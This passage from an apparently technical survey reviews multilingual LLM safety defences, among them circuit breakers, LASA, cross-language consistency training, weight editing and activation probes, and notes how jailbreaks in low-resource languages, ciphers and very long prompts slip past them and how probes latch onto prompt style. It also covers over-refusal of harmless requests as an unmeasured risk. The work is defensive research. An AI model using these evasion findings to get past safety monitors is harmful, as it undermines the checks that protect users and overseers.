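The researchers would also need to add the harmfulness direction and have native speakers read the replies. If the model then refused the harmful requests fluently and answered their harmless twins normally, that would show it had lacked only a strong enough signal. If it refused both equally often, the edit would be causing refusals regardless of whether a request was harmful. If it kept giving fluent, harmful answers to requests that scored as harmful, the failure would be in the later steps that turn a judgement of harm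 into a refusal.

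## Does training on internal representations make refusal carry over better?

Training on internal representations has made refusal carry over to Swahili much better than text-level training on the same languages has. In languages the models know better, text-level methods often do about as well. These results come from open models, mostly with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Almost none of the studies measured how often the trained models refuse harmless requests in languages other than English.

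### Disrupting the answer

An attacker can phrase a request in many ways and in any language, but a successful attack always produces harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore built circuit breakers, which act on the internal states that produce it. If those states are similar across languages, the defence should also work in languages missing from its training data.

Training starts with two copies of a chat model. One stays fixed, and the other gets small LoRA modules that training can change. Both copies read the same text. Let $h$ be the fixed copy's activation and $h'$ the trainable copy's. For harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the rerouting loss and the retain loss are

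$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h'(x_s), h(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

The rerouting loss falls to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The retain loss penalises any change on ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, on refusals of harmful requests. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

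where $\alpha$ is a constant. Rerouting gets all the weight at first and half of it by the end. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and the 150 training steps took 20 minutes on one GPU.

A model with circuit breakers doesn't always refuse. Under attack, it often begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text. That prevents the harm but gives the user no explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting when this happens and showing a message instead.

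### Circuit breakers in six languages

Zou and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the HarmBench requests, then translated the replies back into English for judging. For Mistral 7B, they also tested a version with text-level adversarial training against optimised strings of characters. The table shows attack success, and the English row is for untranslated requests.

| Language | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
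|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Mandarin | 50.7% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 3.3% |
| Italian | 50.7% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 26.6% | 3.7% |
| Ukrainian | 50.7% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 21.1% | 3.3% |
| Thai | 31.2% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Zulu | 6.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Guarani | 14.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |

In Mistral, the representation-level method, circuit breakers, had no advantage over adversarial training on translated requests. Adversarial training did better in four of the six languages other than English, with an average of 4.7% against 7.3%.

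The adversarially trained model's low rates may be partly due to refusing too much or writing badly. It refused 10.6% of harmless English requests, compared with 3.4% for the model with circuit breakers. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.5. It also gave harmful answers more often in English than in any other language, which would be odd if it had simply learned to refuse better. Across ten test conditions, most of them attacks in English, attacks on it had an average success rate of 31.7%, compared with 9.8% for the model with circuit breakers.

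The Mistral results are also weak evidence about refusals that fail to carry over, because the original model answered most harmful requests even in English. Llama 3 is a better test. Attacks on the original model succeeded about twice as often in Mandarin, Italian, Ukrainian and Thai as in English. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate to less than 4% in all four, which nearly closed the gap between languages, but there was no adversarially trained Llama for comparison.

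The table is least informative for low-resource languages. Both original models gave fewer harmful answers in Zulu than in any other language, the reverse of what Yong and colleagues found in GPT-4. Zou and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the two small models couldn't write a useful answer in Zulu, so there was little harm for circuit breakers to prevent.

The original tests also covered only single-turn conversations. Later attacks, some tailored to the defence and others spread over several turns, got past circuit breakers far more often than one would expect from those tests.

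### Connecting a harm detector to the reply

LASA, the method that Yang and colleagues built around the semantic bottleneck, tries to make the model refuse in words. It has three stages.

1. Find the bottleneck layer.
2. Freeze the model and train a small neural network to classify requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer.
3. Train the model to write its reply given both the request and the classifier's verdict.

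If $h$ is the activation at the bottleneck, the classifier computes a score $z = f_\phi(h)$. With $s = 1$ for a harmful request and $s = 0$ for a harmless one, its loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\big[s \log \sigma(z) + (1 - s)\log(1 - \sigma(z))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The labelled requests are in English, Chinese and Korean only.

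In the third stage, the paper's equations condition the reply on $z$, but the model receives the classifier's result as text. If the classifier flags a request, a sentence is added before the reply saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse it in the user's language. Otherwise, the model replies as normal. Yang and colleagues train the model with KTO, a preference method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies.

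LASA is therefore closer to a detector with an instruction attached than to a new way of representing harm. An ordinary multilingual classifier that reads the request as text might work as well when paired with the same instruction, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

When the third stage was trained with KTO, SFT or ORPO (which combines SFT with preference training) instead, Llama's average attack success rate was between 2.8% and 4.0%. The detector and its sentence seem to matter much more than the training method. Adding the detector to SFT reduced Qwen's rate of harmful answers to Swahili requests from 59% to 15.5%, and Llama's from 41.5% to 19%, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench.

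### Most of the advantage is in Swahili

The next table covers the three low-resource languages in LASA's tests, none of which was in its training data. Each cell gives attack success for the original model, the best of six text-level methods, and LASA.

| Model and test | Swahili | Bengali | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 46% / 19% / 8% | 39% / 9% / 5% | 9% / 0% / 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 58% / 23% / 16% | 65% / 15% / 17% | 12% / 0% / 2% |
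| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | 56% / 44% / 13% | 27% / 11% / 5% | 8% / 2% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 86% / 56% / 25% | 52% / 14% / 16% | 26% / 1% / 6% |

LASA clearly beats the best text-level method in Swahili. In Bengali it does so on MultiJail but not on HarmBench, and in Javanese the best text-level method is slightly ahead in three of the four rows. Picking the best of six methods separately for each cell favors the text-level methods, so comparing LASA with one of them throughout is fairer.

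ORPO is the strongest text-level method on HarmBench. Over all ten languages, LASA's average is lower than ORPO's in both models (3.9% against 4.3% in Llama, and 5.6% against 7.5% in Qwen). Without Swahili, ORPO's average is lower in both (2.2% against 2.6% in Llama, and 2.1% against 3.4% in Qwen). On MultiJail, LASA still leads the best text-level method without Swahili, but by less than one percentage point.

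This pattern supports the view that ordinary safety training leaves some shared concepts unused. Aziz and colleagues found that both models rank harmful Swahili prompts above harmless ones but refuse fewer than 40% of the harmful ones. A method that uses the harm signal directly can improve refusal most in languages like Swahili, and has little room to improve it where text-level training already produces refusals.

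The Swahili figures are approximate. Nearly all the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language. GPT-4o judged the replies, and in a manual check its verdicts were right for 80% of the Swahili replies, compared with at least 95% in every other language. GPT-4o also had to label each reply safe or unsafe, with no category for nonsense. Some of Qwen's Swahili refusals barely make sense, such as one the paper translates as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before."

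The gap between training on internal representations and text-level training in Llama is also uncertain. DPO's Swahili rate on MultiJail is 19% in the paper's main results but 29% in its appendix. If the appendix is right, KTO was the only text-level method to get as low as 19%.

### Does it have to be the middle layer?

Yang and colleagues tested this in Llama by training the classifier at four other layers, two near the input and two near the output. The attack success rate rose with distance from the bottleneck. It averaged 8.0% with the classifier at the final layer, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO without a classifier.

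This is the best evidence that LASA depends on shared representations. The final-layer version used the same labelled requests and the same inserted sentence, but did worse than plain text-level training. But the experiment tested only five layers in one model, so it can't show that the bottleneck is better than the layers next to it. The formula for finding the bottleneck may matter less than choosing a layer somewhere in the middle.

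### The model still has to know the language

A classifier can't find harm in a middle layer if the model never represented the request properly. Yang and colleagues therefore compared two accuracies in Swahili across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. One was the model's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. The other was how well the classifier told harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. The results fit a curve that rises and then levels off:

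$$\text{Acc}_{\text{safety}} = c\,\big(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}_{\text{MMLU}}}\big).$$

Here $c$ is the highest accuracy the classifier can reach, and $a$ and $b$ set how quickly accuracy approaches $c$. Each extra point on MMLU removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Improving a model's Swahili therefore helps the classifier a lot when the model knows little Swahili and hardly at all when it already knows the language well.

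The fit is very close, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, but this is less impressive given that the curve has three adjustable parameters and the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models. Larger models are also better at many things besides Swahili, so the data can't separate the effect of knowing the language from the effect of model size. Fits for Thai and for the Qwen3 models are looser, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.90.

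The general trend is still plausible, and it limits what LASA can do. Llama and Qwen average 44% and 43% on MMLU in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Models of similar size scored between 23% and 35% in four of the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied. The curve predicts a weaker classifier in those languages, and replies would probably be less coherent too. For a language such as Bambara, where the model's processing stays far from English in every layer, the model's internal representations may contain nothing LASA can use.

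With LASA, the average attack success rate stayed at about 3% to 4% as the size of the Qwen models increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Pulling translations together

LASA relies on whatever the model's languages already share. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, tried to increase that overlap. They trained on English replies alone, but gave the model each prompt in ten languages and added a loss that rewards similar activations for all ten versions.

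For each version of a prompt, they take the activation at the last token, pass it through a linear map and scale the result to length 1. The ten vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all ten vectors lie along one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The consistency loss for one prompt is

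$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss favours the largest value.

With two languages, if the vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1 + |c|}$ and $\sqrt{1 - |c|}$. Vectors at right angles give 1 and 1, while identical vectors give 1.41 and 0. Reducing the loss therefore pulls the vectors for a prompt and its translation onto the same line.

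The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The three safe-reply columns use held-out requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training. *MPO* (2025), a text-level method for multilingual safety, trains the model to have the same reward gap in other languages as in English. The reward gap is roughly how much a model prefers a safe reply to a harmful one.

| Training | Safe replies, English | Safe replies, Swahili | Safe replies, ten-language average | Harmful answers, Swahili MultiJail |
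|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 6.1% | 59.6% | 30.8% |
| DPO in English | 99.4% | 7.2% | 66.4% | 25.1% |
| MPO | 81.1% | 4.4% | 65.5% | 0.3% |
| DPO and consistency loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 95.9% | 0.6% |

The jump from 7% to 93% in Swahili doesn't mean that 93% of the replies had been harmful before. Most of the model's Swahili replies after MPO training were probably nonsense, since it gave safe replies to only 4% of the requests in one test and harmful answers to only 0.3% in the other. The PKU-SafeRLHF judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 and may have given nonsense a low score, while the MultiJail judge had a separate category for invalid replies.

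On MultiJail, the consistency loss cut harmful answers in Swahili from 25% to less than 1%, much better than English DPO but no better than MPO. Its advantage over MPO is that the model seems to give usable safe replies. The MultiJail category for invalid replies may also explain why the untrained Qwen had a Swahili rate of 31% here and 56% in Yang and colleagues' study.

Bu and colleagues also came close to measuring invariance directly by comparing, for each request, the verdicts (safe or unsafe) on the replies in every pair of languages. In Qwen, the share of pairs that agreed rose from 50% to 97%, while English DPO alone raised it only to 54%. They report 99.9% for Gemma 2 9B, but that can't be quite right, because the differences between that model's safety rates across languages alone imply that at least 1.5% of pairs disagreed.

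The internal measurements fit these results. Across 20 requests, English DPO left the similarities between languages as uneven as before, while the consistency loss made them uniformly high. This difference supports Yang and colleagues' claim that text-level training in high-resource languages does little to connect refusal with shared meaning, at least in Qwen.

The benefit also extended to languages outside the training set. Across Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, the average attack success rate against Qwen on MultiJail was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after either DPO or MPO, and 0.5% with the consistency loss. But only Javanese is low-resource, and few attacks in these languages succeeded even before training. Swahili was in the training set, so its result is not comparable with LASA's, which used no Swahili.

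### Why the best layer differs

Bu and colleagues got their safest models by applying the consistency loss at the last layers, where LASA's classifier worked badly. These results are compatible because the two methods use the layers differently. LASA's classifier never trains on Swahili, so it needs a layer where the representations of English and Swahili are already similar. The consistency loss uses prompts in all the languages and can make their representations similar at any layer. Changes near the output affect the reply more directly.

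Making the representations of different languages more similar in the last layers may damage the information those layers hold about which language to write in. When Bu and colleagues trained on the final layer, Qwen's average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Training Qwen on middle-to-late layers instead gave better knowledge scores but improved safety less.

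The model may also refuse in the wrong language. All the replies in training were in English, and the model chooses the first word of its reply from the activation that the loss makes similar across languages. An English refusal of a Swahili request would count as safe. The main results don't include the share of replies in the user's language, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### Changing the weights without training

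Developers can also calculate a change to the weights directly. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) first identified "safety neurons", feed-forward neurons that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Increasing the activity of the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages. The reduction was smaller in languages whose own safety neurons overlapped little with the English ones, where the strengthened signal may be the wrong one.

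They therefore looked for a change $\Delta W$ in the weights of the safety neurons that makes harmful prompts in other languages activate them as English prompts do. For each layer, they minimised

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2.$$

The matrix $X_{\text{low}}$ contains the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other languages, and $D$ is the gap between the neurons' current activity and the English target. The term with $X_{\text{safe}}$ discourages changes on harmless prompts, and the last term keeps the edit small. Limiting the rank of $\Delta W$ restricts the edit to a few directions. This problem has an exact solution, so it doesn't require gradual training.

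The edit helped, but usually less than text-level training. Liang and colleagues tested seven models on 313 harmful requests in eight languages. For Qwen2.5 7B in Bengali, the edit reduced unsafe replies from 98 to 60, *MPO* reduced them to 25, and using both reduced them to 11. On average, MPO did better than the edit in all five Qwen models and worse in both Llama models, while the combination did best in every model. In Hebrew, though, the edit slightly increased unsafe replies in both Llama models.

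The combination works better than MPO alone, so text-level training must leave something for the edit to correct. That correction may be simple. In Llama 3.2 1B, limiting the edit to 4 directions gave about the same attack success as allowing 512 (15% and 16%). However, every test language was also used to calculate the edit, so the study doesn't test whether the edit carries over to new languages.

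Text-level training can be enough when examples are available in every language, as Krasnodębska and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and twelve European languages. Such examples are harder to collect for languages with little text online, and representation-level methods are promising mainly because they need fewer of them. LASA needs no examples in the target language, and the consistency loss needs only translated prompts.

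### Attacking the activations during training

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by simulating them inside it. At each step, an optimiser searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful reply more likely. The model then trains to refuse despite that change:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(h + \delta), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(h + \delta^*).$$

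The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In principle, this training could help when refusal signals are weak. If translation into Swahili moves a harmful request a short distance away from refusal, a model that has learned to refuse throughout the surrounding region should still refuse it.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models given the kind of adversarial training used for the Mistral model above, and the training took far less computing. *MULBERE*, by Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), extends the method to jailbreaks in several languages. Whether training in English alone would be enough depends on how far translation moves the activations. If the changes made to activations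 during training are kept small enough to leave ordinary requests unaffected, they may not cover a language that the model represents very differently from English.

### The missing test of harmless requests

Any of these methods could reduce attack success by making the model refuse nearly everything in Swahili, and tests of knowledge and mathematics wouldn't reveal it.

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal, but only in English. Of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Mistral refused 2.0% before circuit-breaker training and 3.4% after. Llama 3's rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The training data included XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the increase might have been larger without it.

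Yang and colleagues report no over-refusal rate for LASA in any language. Its average scores on general tests stayed the same or improved slightly, but a false alarm is especially harmful in this design because it inserts an instruction to refuse. The competence curve doesn't show how often false alarms occur, since overall accuracy combines them with missed harm. Yang and colleagues also tested only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, where a detector should make the fewest mistakes.

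The consistency loss carries a different risk because it pulls translations of a request together without keeping requests with different meanings apart. The DPO examples have to do that, and the preferred reply in all of them is the safe one. Bu and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless requests in their main results. Liang and colleagues include harmless prompts when calculating their edit, but then test only knowledge and mathematics.

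The gate that Aziz and colleagues built shows that over-refusal doesn't have to increase much, but it used labelled harmless examples in the target language, which LASA doesn't use. Testing LASA on legitimate Swahili requests that resemble the harmful ones would show how many of its new refusals depend on the request being harmful.

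## Can a detector that reads internal states work in languages it was not trained on?

A detector that reads a model's activations can catch most harmful prompts in languages missing from its training data. How often it wrongly flags harmless prompts in those languages is less clear, because many of the test sets contain only harmful ones. In English, such detectors often respond to a request's wording rather than its purpose.

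### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. While the model reads a prompt, the probe turns the activations at one layer into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software can block the prompt or send it for review. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a simple version that scores every token and takes the average:

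$$f(x) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ of $n$, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled prompts. The probe doesn't change the model, whereas the gate that Aziz and colleagues built edits the activations, and LASA adds its classifier's output to the text. A probe adds very little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

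A probe can fail in a new language even if the model represents meaning the same way. Suppose the language adds a constant offset $o_\ell$ to every activation. A linear probe with weights $w$ then shifts every prompt's score by $w^\top o_\ell$. Harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but at a fixed threshold a positive shift causes false alarms and a negative one causes misses. A test with only harmful prompts can't detect the false alarms.

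### OMNIGuard

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025; conference version titled *MULTIGUARD*, 2025) presents a probe designed for many languages at once. The paper uses Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than most of the models used to gather the evidence on refusal directions.

To choose a layer, they used the same kind of comparison as Wu and colleagues. They took the average cosine similarity between English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $l_i$, and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs:

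$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(e_i, l_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j).$$

Across 53 languages, the difference was largest at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through the model. This is slightly deeper than the semantic bottlenecks that Yang and colleagues found in smaller models.

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and on versions of those prompts in 28 other languages and 8 ciphers, such as one that shifts every letter along the alphabet. They then tested it on 12 ciphers and 24 languages left out of training, including Zulu, Amharic, Lao and Welsh.

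The probe averaged 81.9% accuracy on languages it was not trained on. PolyGuard and DuoGuard, separate guard models that Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training languages, reached 75.1% and 37.1%. The probe's accuracy on the unseen natural languages alone was probably higher than 81.9%, because a third of the "languages" in that average are ciphers, which it handled worst.

The probe is also fast, taking 0.04 seconds to classify the AdvBench prompts, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the fastest alternative. But only developers who can read the model's activations can use it.

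### What the accuracy figures leave out

Five of the seven test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts. One of the other detectors in the comparison flagged almost nothing, and it scored close to 0% on those five and about 50% on the other two. On the five harmful sets, then, accuracy is just the share of prompts that a detector flags, and flagging everything would earn 100%. Averaging the two kinds of test set separately gives a different picture of the unseen languages:

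| Detector | Five sets of harmful prompts | Two mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 85.8% | 72.1% |
| PolyGuard, fine-tuned | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| DuoGuard, fine-tuned | 30.5% | 53.7% |

OMNIGuard's lead comes entirely from the harmful sets. Fine-tuned PolyGuard is about a point ahead on the mixed sets, and the original PolyGuard beat OMNIGuard by 1 to 3 points on every mixed set in the wider comparison, including one in Thai and one in Ukrainian. OMNIGuard may lead on the harmful sets simply because it flags more prompts.

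Some detectors probably flag text as harmful when they can't interpret it. AegisGuard, another guard model, scored 76% in low-resource languages and 83% on ciphers, though it is unlikely to decode ciphers better than Swahili. OMNIGuard may do this too. Verma and colleagues found that it was sometimes fairly accurate in languages where Llama could barely tell a positive sentence from a negative one. They take this as a good sign, but because most of the test prompts were harmful, a probe that flagged unfamiliar text by default would also look accurate.

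Their test of the layer is more convincing because all four of its test sets include harmless text. Average accuracy was 73.4% at layer 57, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. A probe therefore seems to work better at layers where translations have similar activations, but three alternatives are too few to show that choosing a layer by its score gives the best one.

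### Detectors with an encoder of their own

Other detectors don't read the internal states of the model they protect. They pass the prompt through a separate encoder, a smaller model that turns text into a vector, and classify the vector. This works for commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. Any transfer between languages depends on how the encoder represents them, so it isn't evidence about whether the protected model represents those languages alike.

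In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built MLJailDe's training set from 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. They used a language model to translate the prompts into ten low-resource languages and back. They kept a translation only if it preserved the meaning and, for a jailbreak, still worked. This left 3,471 training examples in eleven languages.

Besides an ordinary classification loss, the training has a loss that groups the vectors by label. If $z_i$ is the vector for prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ contains the other prompts in the batch with the same label, the loss for that prompt is

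$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near neighbours from distant ones. It pulls all jailbreaks together, whatever they ask for and whatever their language. When Jiang and colleagues instead pulled together only versions of the same prompt, the detector caught every jailbreak but raised far more false alarms.

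The study tested the detector on each language after leaving that language out of training. The F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 97.1% and was lowest in Burmese, at 87.7%. Each language had only 60 test prompts, so the Burmese result corresponds to 5 missed jailbreaks and 2 false alarms. Half of the prompts are harmless, unlike in most of OMNIGuard's test sets, so flagging everything would give an F1 of only 66.7%. JBShield, which does read the guarded model's activations, scored 50.7% over all eleven languages.

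MLJailDe needed examples in several languages to do this. When trained only on English, it caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks. Its default encoder is the ordinary DeBERTaV3, and *DeBERTaV3* (2021) presents the multilingual version as a separate model. So MLJailDe didn't start from a representation space built for many languages.

The detector's success in unseen languages is rather puzzling. Eight of the ten languages, including Tamil, Gujarati and Burmese, have a script that none of the other training languages uses. When Jiang and colleagues left out Tamil, the encoder's fine-tuning data contained no Tamil letters, and its earlier training data probably contained few, yet it caught 29 of the 30 Tamil jailbreaks. It seems unlikely that it detected them by their meaning. It may have relied on length and layout, which are often recognisable in jailbreaks, or on names and punctuation, which translation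 can leave unchanged.

### A list of known attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, trained nothing at all. They collected 13,811 unsafe English prompts and turned each into a vector $c$ with BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder. A new prompt $x$ in any language gets the score

$$s(x) = \max_{c} f(x)^\top c,$$

where $f(x)$ is its own vector, so the score is its similarity to the closest known attack. The filter blocks the prompt if the score is high enough. They tested it in English and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The last column gives the share of unsafe prompts caught when the filter may flag at most 1% of harmless ones.

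| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translations | Caught, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections, same source as the list | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 20–23% |
| Prompt injections, another source | 0.99 | 0.85–0.88 | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 | 0.66–0.70 | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.63 | 5–6% |

The kind of prompt affects the filter's accuracy much more than the language does. The two sets of prompt injections consist largely of attacks that follow stock templates. Similarity to known attacks is a good sign of a familiar template, and the filter keeps most of its accuracy when these prompts are translated. JailbreakBench and Aegis contain more varied requests, and the filter does badly on them even in English because similarity to a known attack is a poor sign of harm.

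Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first set by 96%. This is hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which the filter catches at most about a quarter of the unsafe prompts. Another of their tables shows that the full list flagged between 29% and 80% of the harmless prompts in that set, and such a large reduction more likely came with false-alarm rates in that range.

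### The objection that probes learn surface patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built PolyRefuse, argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes on a model's activations have the same weakness. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of ordinary instructions, and it correctly classified at least 98% of held-out prompts from the same two sets.

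The detector did far worse on harmful prompts from collections it was not trained on. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on one set of forbidden questions recognised 0.4% of the AdvBench requests as harmful. Using larger models did not improve the results, and neither did using activations from the middle layer.

To find out what the probes had learned, they had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous part and keeping the rest of the sentence. A request for instructions on making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should label the cleaned prompts harmless. Then they had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, so that the harmless content stayed but the original phrasing went. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset:

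| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, with AdvBench in training | Both | 99.5% |
| AdvBench, with other harmful prompts in training | Harmful | 15–42% |
| AdvBench, cleaned | Harmless | 20.6% |
| AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe flagged about 79% of the cleaned prompts but only 4% once they had lost AdvBench's style, so it had mostly learned to recognise that style. Single words also mattered. False-alarm rates were between 40% and 80% on the harmless questions in XSTest, which use words like "kill" innocently.

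Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short runs of words and has no access to the model. It was usually more than 95% accurate, but they compared it with the probes only on prompts from the training collections. The comparison shows that those collections are easy to tell apart by vocabulary, but it doesn't establish that the probes use the same cues.

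The cleaned prompts are much better evidence, though they don't show that every probe must fail this way. The harmful training prompts had one style and the harmless ones another, with no overlap, so nothing in training penalised the probe for learning style. The models did have the relevant knowledge, since three of them were right at least 96% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful.

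Accuracy at a fixed threshold may also overstate the failure, because harmful prompts that score below the threshold can still rank above harmless ones. The paper doesn't report rankings, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would recover.

### Does transfer to a new script answer the objection?

A detector that reads internal states can partly work in languages it was not trained on. An English word such as "bomb" shares no letters with its Amharic translation, so a probe that had memorised strings of letters would fail in Amharic. Seven of the languages that Verma and colleagues left out of training, including Amharic, Armenian and Hebrew, have scripts that no training language uses. High accuracy in these seven would rule out the possibility that the probe had only memorised strings of letters. However, the averages they report don't separate these seven from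 the rest, and would have to include harmless prompts to be informative.

But a probe can be superficial without depending on letters. Dumas and colleagues showed that a single word and its translation have partly the same activation in the middle layers. A probe at that depth could respond to the idea of a bomb in any language and still wrongly flag a question about how to survive one. It would transfer very well between languages, even though it would react to a concept much as the English probes react to trigger words.

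Style can survive translation too. An instruction is still an instruction in Amharic, and a long role-play introduction is still long. OMNIGuard's test prompts are mostly machine translations of English collections, which should preserve much of the original style. The filter built by Alanova and colleagues shows how much transfer can depend on style. It transfers well on stock templates, but on varied requests it has little detection ability to carry over to other languages.

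Translating the cleaned prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train a probe on English, then test it in Amharic on harmful prompts, their cleaned versions and the paraphrases. If the probe flagged only the harmful prompts, it would be detecting something close to harmfulness in both languages. If it also flagged the cleaned prompts, it would be detecting style. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Wang, Wei and colleagues ran this test, and Wang, Wei and colleagues worked mainly with English data.

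### Making probes hold up on new prompts

More varied training seems to help. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on 13 collections of prompts, leaving out one at a time for testing. Without further changes, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench when HarmBench was left out. Wang, Wei and colleagues had found 7.5% to 29% accuracy for the same model and test set. The two studies use different layers and measures, but an AUC of 0.81 suggests that the probe can rank unfamiliar harmful prompts fairly well.

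David and Fomin improved on this by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction, and the software then removes the instruction so that it doesn't affect the model's reply. Averaged over the collections with malicious prompts, the AUC rose by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, where it was already high.

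Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no explanation, helped about as much as the original instruction in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that the instruction doesn't work by making the model think about harm. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean did nothing in Llama and helped a little in Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from the request to classify, and they don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. In Gemma, the instruction made the differences between malicious and harmless prompts line up better across collections. It might do the same across languages, but their main experiments compare only collections.

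Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike the training data for the probes in *False Sense of Security*, theirs included innocent security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected flagged 6.7% of such questions in a separate test set and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The prompts and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the 79% above, but a probe clearly doesn't have to flag everything that looks like an attack.

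Length was a harder problem. A simple probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. If 20 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.0002. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$f(x) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

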